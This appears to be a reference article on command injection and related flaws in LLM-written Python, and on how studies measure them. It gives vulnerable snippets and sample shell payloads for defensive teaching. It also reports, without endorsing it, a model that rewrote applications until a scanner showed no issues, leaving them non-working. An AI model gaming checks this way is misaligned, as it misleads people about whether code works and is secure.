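# Command injection and other security flaws in Python code written by language models

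## How Python programs run commands, and how injection happens

Command injection is a software flaw that lets outside input change which operating-system command a program runs. Large language models, which power coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, write a lot of Python, and their code often works but contains this flaw or another well-known one. Command injection is CWE-78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of software weakness kept by the American non-profit MITRE. A related flaw, code injection (CWE-94 and CWE-95), lets outside input run as program code, typically through the built-in functions `eval` and `exec` in Python.

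A language model writes code by continuing a text. The user supplies a prompt, which may be half a program or a description in English, and the model works on it as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text. According to He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, the model then produces new tokens one at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, until it reaches an end marker or runs out of length. The probability of a whole program of *n* tokens is the product of the steps:

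$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Basic training raises this probability for existing programs and prose, and the formula has no term for security. Whether the model writes a safe call or an unsafe one depends on how likely each is after the text so far. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that public code contains many unsafe calls, which models learn and can replicate. Later training can change the probabilities, but the model still writes token by token.

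Unsafe code can pass for good code because people usually test programs with ordinary input. A function meant to list a directory passes if it lists the directory. Injection needs input that an ordinary user would never type, so the flaw doesn't show up in normal use. Secure code can also fail a test of whether it works. On a task to greet a web user by name, one model that Huang and colleagues tested wrote secure code that made the name safe for display, but the code failed because it left out the required HTML paragraph tags.

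### The calls that start another program

Python's standard library has several ways to run an external program. Most are in the `subprocess` module, which was meant to replace the older `os.system` function.

| Call | What it gives back | Does a shell run? |
|---|---|---|
| `subprocess.run` | An object with the exit status and any captured output | Only with `shell=True` |
| `subprocess.call` | The exit status | Only with `shell=True` |
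| `subprocess.check_output` | The program's output, or an exception if the program reports failure | Only with `shell=True` |
| `subprocess.Popen` | An object for the process, which may still be running | Only with `shell=True` |
| `os.system` | The exit status | Always |

The `subprocess` functions differ mainly in the middle column. All of them are built on `Popen`. The Python documentation's *subprocess* page gives `run(...).returncode` as a replacement for `call(...)` when the caller also wants output, and `run(..., check=True, stdout=PIPE).stdout` as the equivalent of `check_output(...)`. Security depends on the last column and on what goes into the command, not on which of these functions the programmer chooses.

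A shell is a program that interprets commands typed at a prompt. On Linux and macOS, Python uses `/bin/sh` by default. The shell gives certain characters special meaning. A vertical bar feeds one program's output to the next, an asterisk matches file names, and a semicolon ends one command and lets another follow. With `shell=True`, Python passes the command string to the shell, which interprets it as if someone had typed it. Without that option, Python runs the program directly, with no shell, and the caller normally supplies a list in which the program and each argument are separate items.

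The default, `shell=False`, is safer, but on Linux and macOS it treats a plain string as the name of a program, with no arguments. `run("ls -l")` fails because the system looks for a program named "ls -l", space included. Either splitting the string into `["ls", "-l"]` or adding `shell=True` removes the error.

Generated code that uses `subprocess` instead of `os.system` can still run commands through a shell, which leaves it open to injection if the command includes untrusted input. The Python documentation shows `os.system("mycmd" + " myarg")` becoming `call("mycmd" + " myarg", shell=True)`, which keeps the shell, though it notes that the shell is usually unnecessary. Two functions carried over from Python 2, `subprocess.getoutput` and `subprocess.getstatusoutput`, always invoke a shell.

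### One function, unsafe and repaired

Huang and colleagues print a typical piece of model output for a web application that lists a directory. With a function header added, it looks like this:

```python
def list_directory():
    dirname = request.args.get("dirname")
    cmd = f"ls {dirname}"
    return subprocess.check_output(cmd, shell=True)
```

The second line reads a parameter from the web request. The third uses an f-string, Python's notation for inserting a variable into text, to build the command. If the user asks for `reports`, the shell runs `ls reports`, as intended.

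The parameter is untrusted input, meaning data that someone outside the program can choose. If it holds `somefile; rm -rf ~`, an example from the Python documentation's *shlex* page, the shell receives `ls somefile; rm -rf ~`. Nothing in that string marks which part came from the user, so the shell treats the semicolon as a separator between two commands. It runs `ls` and then `rm`, which deletes the home directory of the account that the web application uses.

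MITRE's *CWE-78* entry points out that the flaw can let attackers run commands on an operating system to which they have no direct access, as with a web application. Injected commands run with the program's privileges, so the damage can be greater when the program has more privileges than it needs. The attacker's actions may also appear to come from the application itself. (CWE-78 sits under a broader entry, MITRE's *CWE-77*, which covers commands of any kind. Published counts do not always keep the two numbers apart.)

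The repair is shorter than the flaw:

```python
    return subprocess.check_output(["ls", dirname])
```

When the command is a list and `shell=True` is removed, no shell interprets the name. On Linux and macOS, Python passes the operating system a program and an array of arguments, and the semicolon is just a character in the second item. `ls` looks for a single file or directory called "somefile; rm -rf ~", finds none and reports failure. `check_output` then raises an exception, which a finished application would catch. If the programmer writes the list but leaves `shell=True` in, the shell on these systems takes only the first item as its command, so `ls` never receives the directory name and lists the current directory instead.

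Risk therefore depends on whether a shell reads a string that contains untrusted input. `check_output("dmesg | grep hda", shell=True)` uses a shell, but the command is fixed, so an attacker cannot inject anything. Helper functions are harder to judge. The *CWE-78* page in the Python guide of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, shows a function `list_dir(dirname)` that joins `dirname` to a command string with `shell=True`. The function alone does not reveal where `dirname` comes from. The code is an exploitable vulnerability if a web user's text reaches it, but if only the program's own constants do, it is an insecure pattern that would become unsafe if untrusted input ever arrived. Scanners that check code without running it often cannot determine which case applies.

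Untrusted input also comes from less obvious places than a web form. OpenSSF gives the example of a user who can upload files or create folders. The dangerous text is then a folder name that is already on the server's disk when the program reads it.

On Windows, passing arguments as a list does not always avoid the shell. Windows programs receive a single command string, so Python converts the list into one. This works for ordinary programs, but Windows may run batch files (names ending in `.bat` or `.cmd`) in a system shell even if the caller did not request one, and the shell may then interpret characters that Python did not escape. For a program that deliberately passes untrusted arguments to a batch file, the Python documentation suggests considering `shell=True`, despite the usual advice against it, so that Python can escape special characters.

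Passing arguments as a list also gives no protection when the user chooses the program. MITRE treats this as a separate kind of CWE-78, in which the application takes an entire command from outside and runs it. Splitting that command into a list still runs the attacker's program. The natural fix is to allow only a fixed set of commands.

### Quoting, and what a list still lets through

Some programs need a shell, perhaps because a long pipeline already exists as one string. For these Python offers `shlex.quote`, which wraps a value so that a Unix shell treats it as a single item:

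```python
    cmd = f"ls {shlex.quote(dirname)}"
    return subprocess.check_output(cmd, shell=True)
```

If the filename is `somefile; rm -rf ~`, quoting it with `shlex.quote` gives the shell `ls 'somefile; rm -rf ~'`, and the quotation marks make the shell treat the semicolon as an ordinary character. The function is designed only for Unix shells, however, and the Python documentation warns that using its output in other shells, including those on Windows, can allow command injection. The programmer must also remember to quote every value in every command, since a single unquoted value can allow injection. A command that passes through two shells needs two rounds of quoting, as when `ssh` sends it to another machine, where a second shell reads it. The documentation recommends considering an argument list first.

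Neither method deals with a name that begins with a hyphen. Most command-line programs treat such a word as an option. MITRE's *CWE-88* entry, on argument injection, has an example close to the one here: a script admits only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a file name, which rules out semicolons, and then passes the name to `ls`. A user who supplies `-aR` gets a listing of the whole directory tree. `subprocess.check_output(["ls", dirname])` has the same weakness, and `shlex.quote` returns `-aR` unchanged because no shell would misread it. The remedy is a double hyphen, by which many programs mark the end of their options:

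```python
    return subprocess.check_output(["ls", "--", dirname])
```

With `ls`, an unwanted option leaks some file names. Other programs have options that write files or start further programs, and there argument injection can be as bad as command injection. OpenSSF gives an example using one of these programs, the Unix search tool `find`. The code joins a folder name to a `find` command, splits the resulting string at its spaces with `shlex.split`, and runs the list without a shell. The folder name contains spaces, so it is split into several arguments, including the option that makes `find` run another program. The call looks like the safe form because it uses `shell=False`, but the boundary between command and data was lost when the code joined them into one string. If the code had put the folder name into the list as a single item, it would have stayed one argument, spaces included.

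Argument injection also occurs in released software. MITRE lists a Python dependency manager that avoided command injection when it called Git but accepted input beginning with a hyphen, which could allow code execution. GCVE's February 2026 record, *Weblate has an argument injection in management console*, describes a web-based translation tool that passed unchecked input to `ssh-add` in versions before 5.16.0.

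The double hyphen leaves one more hole in the directory example. The user can still name any directory that the application's account may read, which is a different flaw, path traversal (CWE-22). MITRE recommends using library calls in place of external programs wherever possible, and here Python's `pathlib` module removes the command altogether:

```python
BASE = Path("/srv/files").resolve()

def list_directory():
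    dirname = request.args.get("dirname", "")
    target = (BASE / dirname).resolve()
    target.relative_to(BASE)   # raises an error outside BASE
    return "\n".join(item.name for item in target.iterdir())
```

OpenSSF publishes a similar repair, but its version may check one folder and list another. It checks the name relative to the user's home directory, then lists it relative to the directory the program is running in. The version above avoids this by checking and listing the same path.

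### eval and exec run Python

`eval` takes a string that holds a Python expression, such as `2 + 3`, and returns its value. `exec` runs whole statements and returns nothing. Both parse the string as Python, not as shell syntax, so escaping it with `shlex.quote` doesn't help. If untrusted input reaches either function, the user can run their own code inside the program. This is code injection, which has a general entry, CWE-94, and a narrower one, CWE-95, for code that a program evaluates as it runs. It can do at least as much harm as command injection, because injected Python can read the program's variables and can also call `os.system`.

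Programs rarely need `eval` or `exec` to handle untrusted data, since often they only have to turn text into a number or a list. Fedora's *The Python Programming Language*, a chapter of the Linux distribution's defensive coding guide, advises against both functions in general and recommends `int` and `float` for numbers. It also rules out running untrusted code in a restricted environment within Python, because such sandboxes do not work reliably.

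For lists, dictionaries and other plain values there is `ast.literal_eval`:

```python
values = eval(text)               # runs any Python expression in text
values = ast.literal_eval(text)   # accepts plain values only
```

`literal_eval` doesn't look up names or call functions, so it accepts `[1, 2, 3]` but raises an error on a function call. It also raises an error on `2 + 3`, so a calculator needs a small arithmetic parser. `literal_eval` prevents code injection, but a fairly small input can still exhaust memory or crash the interpreter. For data from the web, a format with its own parser, such as JSON, is the better choice.

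The name `exec` causes confusion when people classify flaws. Python's `os.execv`, `os.execvpe` and related functions replace the running program with another one and pass its arguments separately, as C's `execve` does. They don't run Python source or start a shell, and `subprocess` launches programs in much the same way on Linux and macOS. In PHP and Node.js, `exec` passes a string to a shell, so it belongs with `os.system`. Java's `Runtime.exec` normally starts a single program, but MITRE shows that it becomes injectable when that program is the Windows shell. A finding about "exec" may therefore be code injection in Python, command injection in PHP, or harmless, and it is easy to misclassify in a count that combines languages.

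### Other flaws common in generated Python

Published flaw rates for generated code usually cover several types of flaw. In the main benchmark that Huang and colleagues use, only two of the 18 test tasks concern command injection, so a model could fail both and still score well overall. The other tasks include flaws in C and several of the flaws in the table below. Two of the flaws in the table have the same cause as command injection, because data ends up as part of a language, SQL in one case and HTML in the other. He and Vechev reproduce a real fix for an HTML flaw, in which one added call to `markupsafe.escape` stops a user's text from running as a script in other people's browsers. Deserialisation, which rebuilds Python objects from stored data, is more like `eval`. OpenStack's *Avoid dangerous file parsing and object serialization libraries* notes that the PyYAML library has a safe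 way to load data, while `pickle` has none.

| Flaw | Typical form in Python | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | An f-string puts user input into a database query | Query placeholders, with the values passed separately |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | The program opens a user-supplied path that may contain `..` | Resolve the path, then check that it lies in the allowed directory |
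| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | `pickle.loads` on untrusted data | JSON, or `yaml.safe_load` for YAML |
| Weak randomness (CWE-330) | The `random` module generates passwords or session tokens | The `secrets` module |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | A password or key sits in the source code | An environment variable or a secrets manager |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | User input goes into a web page unescaped | `markupsafe.escape`, or templates that escape automatically |

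## How studies decide that generated code is vulnerable

A published flaw rate depends heavily on how the study checked the code. Most studies use static analysis, which checks code for flaws without running it. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) surveyed nine studies of secure code generation published in leading software-engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analysis tools, and five of those used both Bandit and CodeQL. Other studies run the generated programs and attack them, or have people read the code.

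### Patterns, data flow, tests and reviewers

Bandit, a free pattern-matching scanner for Python, parses a program into a syntax tree and runs a set of checks on each part, such as each function call. A check that matches produces a warning with a severity, a confidence level and a CWE number. In version 1.7.9, the check for `shell=True` assigns Low severity if the command is a string literal and High if it is anything else. A variable gets High even when the line above sets it to a fixed string, and so does a command that the programmer has made safe with `shlex.quote`. OpenSSF notes that Bandit also seems to report every use of `os.system`, sanitised or not.

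Semgrep, which handles many languages, uses rules that look like the code they match. Its *subprocess-shell-true* rule, which derives from Bandit's check, matches a `subprocess` call with `shell=True` unless the command is a literal string. Rules of this kind find insecure patterns but don't establish whether untrusted input reaches the call.

GitHub's CodeQL stores the program in a database and searches for a path along which data can travel from an input source, such as a web request parameter, to a dangerous call. GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line* page describes the search for command injection, and its *Code injection* page describes the one for `eval` and `exec`. Neither search flags a call that is passed only a constant, so a CodeQL report is better evidence of an exploitable vulnerability than the presence of a dangerous call alone. It is not proof, because CodeQL doesn't run the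 program and the path it finds may never occur in practice.

CodeQL also has to identify where the input comes from, and generated code is often a lone helper function with no caller. *Merge pull request #4354 from RasmusWL/python-command-execution-modeling* (Taus, 2020), a change to CodeQL's command-injection query, shows that the query accepted only remote input as a source, so it would report nothing for a helper that joins its own parameter to a shell command. GitHub's *Unsafe shell command constructed from library input* page describes a separate query that covers the inputs of library functions. GitHub rates that query's precision as medium and includes it only in the larger sets of queries, so two studies that use CodeQL can get different counts from the same file.

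Running the program gives more direct evidence. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used BaxBench, a collection of web-application tasks. A test harness starts each generated application in a container, checks that it works, and tries a set of exploits. A successful exploit shows that the flaw is exploitable, but an application may still be vulnerable if every exploit fails, because the set may lack an attack that would have worked or the application may never have started.

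Human reviewers can take a program's purpose into account, but their answers depend on the question they are given. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers decided whether each program contained one named flaw. On the 108 programs that two of them read, they agreed almost completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers a broader question, whether a program had any vulnerability exploitable in the context of its task. The engineers agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, a kappa of 0.36. One judged 30 of the 50 programs secure, and the other judged 17 secure. Lunghi and colleagues used a language model to score one of their benchmarks, and it agreed with each engineer on slightly more than 70% of the programs, more often than the engineers agreed with each other.

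### Four calls compared

The methods give different results on these four calls, which use the directory example from the previous section:

```python
import subprocess

dirname = request.args.get("dirname")

subprocess.check_output("dmesg | grep hda", shell=True)
subprocess.check_output(f"ls {dirname}", shell=True)
subprocess.check_output(["ls", dirname])
exec("print('ready')")
```

| Call | Bandit | CodeQL | A test that tries command and code injection |
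|---|---|---|---|
| Constant string, `shell=True` | Two Low warnings | Nothing | No flaw |
| String with web parameter, `shell=True` | One High warning | Command injection | Command injection |
| Argument list with web parameter | Two Low warnings | Nothing, under the 2020 rule | No flaw |
| `exec` on a constant | One Medium warning | Nothing | No flaw |

Only the f-string call allows command injection, and every method catches it. Bandit also reports the other three. According to Bandit's *B603* page, a subprocess call without a shell is "not vulnerable to shell injection attacks", but the check still gives it a Low warning so that the programmer will look at the input. The constant string gets a Low warning for using a shell at all. (Bandit's documentation promises Medium for a constant that contains special shell characters, such as the vertical bar here, but the code of version 1.7.9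 has no such level.)

The second Low warning on each of these calls comes from a check for partial paths. The code runs `ls` and `dmesg` without their full paths, such as `/bin/ls`. Someone who can change which folders the system searches for programs could make a different program run under the same name. This is a separate problem from command injection through a web user's input, but Bandit gives both the same CWE number.

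The warning on `exec` is also in the wrong category. Bandit's *B102* check tags it CWE-78, OS command injection, although running Python from a string is code injection. The check reports any use of `exec` as Medium, even with a constant string like the one in its documentation. Semgrep's *exec-detected* rule skips literal strings and uses CWE-95. These two Semgrep rules would report only the f-string call.

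All six of Bandit's warnings on the four calls carry the number CWE-78. The first line adds a seventh, because Bandit's check B404 fires when a program imports `subprocess`. A study that counts warnings by CWE number would record seven cases of command injection in this file, although there is only one. If the programmer repairs the f-string call by passing an argument list, the file no longer has any command injection, but the count rises to eight because two Low warnings replace one High warning.

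A severity threshold helps. If the study keeps only Medium and High warnings, the original file has two, one for the f-string and one for the harmless `exec`. Lunghi and colleagues counted only Bandit warnings of Medium severity or higher, while Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, flagged a file if it had any warning.

Real code also triggers low-severity warnings. In *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?*, Mertens (2026) ran Bandit on a 1,500-line script that was almost entirely AI-written. Four of the warnings were labelled CWE-78 (OS command injection), all with Low severity. One was for importing the subprocess module, and three were for subprocess calls without a shell. That is 2.7 "command injection" findings per thousand lines, none involving a shell. Mertens judged the results acceptable because the script ran internally on trusted data.

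CodeQL's treatment of argument lists is less clear than the table suggests. When a call contains a list, CodeQL's 2020 code treats only the first item as the command. Here that item is the constant `ls`, so CodeQL reports nothing. If the program first stores the list in a variable, CodeQL's 2020 code treats the whole variable as the command and could report an equally safe call. In GitHub's documentation, however, the example of bad code is an argument list with user input as its second item, which the 2020 code would not report.

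When code passes a command as an argument list, whether a test that runs the code finds a flaw depends on the inputs it tries. A semicolon won't start a second command, but other inputs may still cause argument injection (CWE-88) or path traversal (CWE-22). Those flaws belong in a count of all flaws but not in a count of command injection. CodeQL tags its command-injection query with both CWE-78 (command injection) and CWE-88, so the two are hard to separate in its results.

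### False alarms and missed flaws

Two measures describe how well a scanner does against a more trusted check:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{vulnerable programs flagged}}{\text{all programs flagged}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{vulnerable programs flagged}}{\text{all vulnerable programs}}$$

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari measured both on 1,080 Python programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Reviewers found the flaw that the task targeted in 39% of the programs.

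| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Semgrep | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Both tools agree | 0.76 | 0.30 |

CodeQL missed about two thirds of the vulnerable programs. It marked only 20% of all programs as vulnerable, so a study that relied on it alone would have reported about half the reviewers' rate. Semgrep marked 40%, which is close to the reviewers' rate only because its errors cancelled out. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 210 secure programs and missed roughly 190 vulnerable ones. Some of these false alarms may be real flaws of another kind, since the reviewers checked each program only for the flaw its task targeted.

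If a study counts a program as vulnerable only when two tools both flag it, it gets fewer false alarms but misses more flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a study by Gong and colleagues that counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL, Bandit or a human reviewer flagged it. This catches more flaws but includes the false alarms of every method.

Lunghi and colleagues compared Bandit and Semgrep with tests that run the code. One of their benchmarks was SecEvalPlus, 140 Python tasks with both functional and security tests. Depending on the model, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, and the scanners flagged 4.2% to 5.6% of those. This very low recall is weak evidence of how well the scanners detect `shell=True`, because both have rules for it, while many of the SecEvalPlus tasks involve flaws that have no recognisable pattern in the code.

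False alarms were the bigger problem on BaxBench. Of the working applications written by the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 41.0% were exploitable, compared with 38.6% of those that the scanners flagged. Flagged applications were therefore no more likely to be exploitable than the rest. The most frequent warning was about a server accepting connections from any address, which the task required. Rules for shells can also raise many false alarms. Astral's *call-with-shell-equals-true (S604)* page, on a similar rule in the Python checker Ruff, calls it "prone to false positives" because it flags any function call with `shell=True`, whatever the function does.

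Pourleyli and colleagues took 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets and looked for flaws in the 654 that produced no warning from Bandit or Semgrep. A language model found possible flaws in 235 of these files, then wrote exploits and ran them in isolated containers. The exploits gave full or partial evidence of a flaw in 95 files, or 14.5% of the 654. The true share could be higher, because nobody attacked the files in which the model found no possible flaw, or lower, because the figure includes partial evidence. The share would probably also differ in ordinary code, since these datasets were built around vulnerable code.

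The 14.5% figure has little bearing on command injection through `subprocess`. The study counted any Bandit warning as a flag, and Bandit warns about the import alone, so a file that imported `subprocess` in the usual way could not have counted as clean. Among the flaws that neither scanner reported, those that the exploits often confirmed included weak random numbers and weak password hashing.

### What the rate is a share of

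Even when two studies agree on which programs are flawed, they can report very different rates. Suppose a model writes five programs for each of 20 web-application tasks, giving 100 programs of 100 lines each. Four of the tasks involve running an external program, so 20 of the programs import `subprocess` and call `ls` once. Eight of these put a web parameter into a shell string, which is unsafe, and the other twelve pass it in an argument list. Two of the eight unsafe programs never start, so a test can exploit only six, which belong to three different tasks. Of the 100 programs, 75 work, including nine of the twelve that use argument lists.

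| What the study reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Exploitable programs, out of all 100 | 6% |
| Exploitable programs, out of the 75 that work | 8% |
| Exploitable programs, out of the 15 that work and run a command | 40% |
| Tasks with at least one exploitable program, out of 20 | 15% |
| Programs with any Bandit warning tagged CWE-78, out of all 100 | 20% |
| Exploitable programs per thousand lines | 0.6 |
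| Bandit warnings tagged CWE-78 per thousand lines | 5.2 |
| Programs that work and are not exploitable, out of all 100 | 69% |

Studies of public repositories usually have to count files or commits (a commit is one saved set of changes), because it is unclear where one program ends. If each program in the example were split over four files, 1.5% of files would contain an exploitable call. If a developer saved all five programs for a task in one commit, 15% of commits would contain one. Rates per thousand lines have a different weakness, because a model that writes longer programs for the same task gets a lower rate even if it makes the same mistakes.

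Broken programs are harder to deal with. The test in the example finds no flaw in 94 of the 100 programs, a security pass rate of 94%, but 25 of those 94 don't work. Leaving out broken programs can greatly change a study's result. When Lunghi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-14B write 84 BaxBench applications, exploits succeeded against 26.2% of them, but against 66.7% of the 12 that passed the functional tests. Broken code can still be exploited. Of the 22 applications that the exploits broke into, 14 had failed a functional test.

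If a study counts every program that resists its exploits as secure, a model can score better by writing programs that don't work. In the same experiment, one method had the model rewrite its applications until Bandit reported no issues. The rewrites changed the address on which the server listened, so nothing outside could reach it. The share of applications that exploits could break into fell from 26.2% to zero, and the share that worked also fell to zero.

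Scanners can also count broken code as secure. Semgrep's rule for `shell=True` comes with an automatic fix that changes `True` to `False`. On Linux, the f-string call then looks for a program named "ls reports" and fails. The rule no longer matches, so a scan would count the broken call as fixed. Lunghi and colleagues avoid this by using a main measure that counts the share of tasks whose program both works and is secure. That share also falls when a model can't do the task, so it is not a rate of security flaws.

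The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. In the invented set, a study that used only the four tasks with external commands would find 30% of programs exploitable instead of 6%. Researchers often choose such tasks deliberately, because a prompt that doesn't call for a command can't test for command injection. The result then measures how often a model writes the flaw when the task gives it the opportunity, not how often the flaw appears in everyday code. RiskyPy, another benchmark that Lunghi and colleagues used, goes further by including only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution. The two scanners flagged 89.6% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working programs on RiskyPy, compared with 3.5% on SecEvalPlus.

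## Tests with fixed prompts, scored without running the code

Many of the best-known figures for insecure generated code come from experiments in which researchers write a set of programming tasks, give the same tasks to one or more models, and scan the resulting programs without running them. These tests take few resources and make it easy to compare models or repeat a measurement. But few of the tasks ask for Python that runs an external command.

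### GitHub Copilot in 2021

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) is an early, much-cited test that is now mainly of historical interest. It evaluated a technical preview of GitHub Copilot, which used OpenAI's Codex model to suggest the next lines of a program as the programmer typed. The usually quoted figure of about 40% vulnerable covers 1,689 programs, including hardware designs in Verilog and many variants of a single database prompt. The main software test was smaller, with 54 scenarios, three for each of 18 types of flaw.

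Each scenario was an incomplete program that a naive completion could make vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for 25 completions of each, dropped duplicates and code that would not compile, and checked the rest only for the flaw that the scenario targeted. They used CodeQL where they could and otherwise read the code themselves.

| Language | Valid programs | Vulnerable | Scenarios with a vulnerable top suggestion |
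|---|---|---|---|
| C | 513 | 258 (50%) | 13 of 25 |
| Python | 571 | 219 (38%) | 11 of 29 |
| Both | 1,084 | 477 (44%) | 24 of 54 |

The top suggestion is the completion in which Copilot had the most confidence, and the one that it showed the programmer by default.

The scoring rules were lenient towards Copilot. When Copilot built an unsafe database query but stopped before using it, Pearce and colleagues counted the code as not vulnerable. If the code called a function that didn't exist, they assumed the function was safe. They also ignored every flaw except the targeted one. On the other hand, they did not check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw or whether the program worked. They had also chosen scenarios in which mistakes were likely, so the 38% for Python is a rate for risky tasks, not for everyday code.

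Three of the 54 scenarios concerned command injection, and only one of those was in Python.

| Task | Language | Vulnerable | Top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `ls` on a directory that the user names | C | 21 of 21 | Vulnerable |
| Run the command `userinfo` on a username | C | 19 of 22 | Vulnerable |
| Web endpoint that runs `ping` on a URL from the user | Python | 15 of 23 | Safe |

Of these 66 programs, 55 (83%) were vulnerable, nearly twice the rate for all flaws. Most of the vulnerable programs came from the C tasks. The rate in Python was 65%, and Copilot's first answer to the ping task was safe. The `ls` and `ping` scenarios both asked for code that made the call safely, so the model had some hint of the danger.

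CodeQL probably missed fewer flaws here than in Firouzi and Ghafari's much broader test, because the ping scenario comes from CodeQL's documentation and takes its input from a web request.

A bigger limitation is that all the Python evidence on command injection comes from a single prompt. Results for the other Python prompts ranged from 0 vulnerable programs out of 18 on a task about redirecting web users to 7 out of 7 on one about unpacking an archive. Small changes to a prompt also affected the results. When Pearce and colleagues asked for code to check whether a web user was a moderator, 11 of 22 programs contained hard-coded credentials, but only 1 of 22 did when the same prompt already loaded the database credentials from environment variables. A ping task with different surrounding code, or a task that ran some other program, might have given a very different rate.

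### The ping task again in 2023

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the 29 Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot. On the ping task, 10 of 22 programs were vulnerable, this time including the top suggestion.

The vulnerable share fell from 65% to 45%, but with so few programs a drop of that size could easily be chance. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ programs is vulnerable, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate, with $z = 1.96$:

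$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 15 of 23 the interval runs from about 45% to 81%, and for 10 of 22 from about 27% to 65%. A related interval for the difference between the two rates runs from a fall of 44 percentage points to a rise of 9. These results therefore do not establish that Copilot got better at avoiding command injection, and they show that its top suggestion got worse.

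The formula also treats the programs as independent draws, but they weren't, because both teams removed duplicates. Suppose Copilot writes the same safe program twenty times and three different unsafe ones. A programmer would see unsafe code 13% of the time, but after removing duplicates the vulnerable share is 75%. Majdinasab and colleagues removed more duplicates than Pearce and colleagues. They treated two programs as the same if only the names and comments differed, and they collected up to 55 suggestions per scenario instead of 25. These differences could explain some of the change in the rate.

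There is also some doubt about what CodeQL counted. Majdinasab and colleagues print one of Copilot's answers to the ping task, apparently the vulnerable top suggestion. Apart from a variant for Windows, it runs the command like this:

```python
command = ["ping", "-c", "1", url]
return subprocess.check_output(command)
```

This is the safe form, an argument list with no shell. Earlier lines accept only addresses that begin with `http://`, `https://` or `ftp://`, so a user can't insert an option either. If CodeQL did flag this program, it was probably because the list is stored in a variable, which CodeQL can misread. Other programs among the 10, or among the 15 in 2021, may be false alarms of the same sort. The printed program also wouldn't work, because `ping` expects a host name, not a web address, but neither team tested whether the programs worked.

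Majdinasab and colleagues give two different sets of rates for all 29 scenarios together. The vulnerable share falls from 36.54% to 27.25% in the abstract and from 35.35% to 25.06% in the introduction. Neither starting figure matches the 38.35% that Pearce and colleagues reported.

The replication's results table lists 112 vulnerable programs out of 411, which is 27.25%. Its discussion section refers to 447 suggestions, and 112 out of 447 is 25.06%. The 36.54% seems to come from a copying error, since the same table lists 1 vulnerable program out of 22 for one of the original credentials tasks, while Pearce and colleagues counted 11 out of 21.

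Some of the overall improvement also comes from changes in measurement. The original team wrote its own CodeQL queries for the archive task and the three tasks on hard-coded credentials. Those queries did not run on the newer version of CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues substituted others, which found no vulnerabilities in any of the four tasks. On a fifth task, about storing passwords, most of the new programs contained errors, and the reviewers marked them as not vulnerable. Without these five tasks, the share of vulnerable programs falls only from 36% to 32%.

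Copilot had also changed. In February 2023 GitHub announced a filter for common insecure patterns. The examples that Majdinasab and colleagues cite from the announcement are hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection, but not command injection. The top suggestion was vulnerable in 5 of the 29 scenarios, down from 11, but in three scenarios, including the ping task, it went from safe to vulnerable.

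### More models, but few tasks on command injection

Later comparisons cover more models and report worse totals. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven tools on 81 Python tasks: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Google Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. The tasks come from LLMSecEval, a set of English descriptions derived from the 2021 Copilot scenarios. The paper appeared in May 2026, but GPT-4o and Claude 3 date from 2024, so it does not test current models.

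At least 73% of the programs from every tool contained a flaw, and for six of the seven tools the share was between 85% and 90%. Morkonda and colleagues checked every program for 12 types of flaw, while the two Copilot studies checked each program for only one. Checking for more types finds more flaws even in identical code, so the higher shares don't mean that these tools were twice as bad as Copilot in 2021.

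The 567 programs produced 995 findings. The largest group, 381, concerned the exposure of sensitive information, and in 69% of those the program switched on debug mode in the web framework Flask. Debug mode is a serious problem on a live website because it can let an attacker run code, but many programmers use it while testing. Morkonda and colleagues used GPT-4o to find six of the flaw types, so the model was also used to check its own programs. This method produced 436 of the findings.

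Command injection accounted for 3 of the 995 findings, two in code from Perplexity and one in code from Claude 3. Three of the 81 tasks targeted this flaw. The seven tools wrote 21 programs for those tasks, so at most 14% of the programs contained a command injection finding.

That count is too low. Although Morkonda and colleagues list no command injection for watsonx, they print a watsonx program as an example of it. It begins:

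```python
def ping_url(url):
    pong = os.system("ping " + url)
```

This is the old ping task without the web endpoint. The code is open to injection if an outsider can choose `url`. CodeQL probably missed it because the function is a helper with no caller. Counting this program brings the total to at least 4 of 21, and CodeQL could have missed others for the same reason, so the result can't show that these tools did better than Copilot had on command injection. The tools did differ from one another, since CodeWhisperer answered the same prompt with 43 lines that checked the input and called `subprocess.run`.

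Prompts can also have the opposite effect on the number of flaws. *Are We There Yet?*, by Santos Galeano, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues, tested three open-weight models in the first half of 2025 to help teach students about security. Each model wrote 12 programs in each of three languages.

| Model | Python findings, all flaws | CWE-78 findings, in Python, C and Java together |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 10 | 8 |
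| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 7 |
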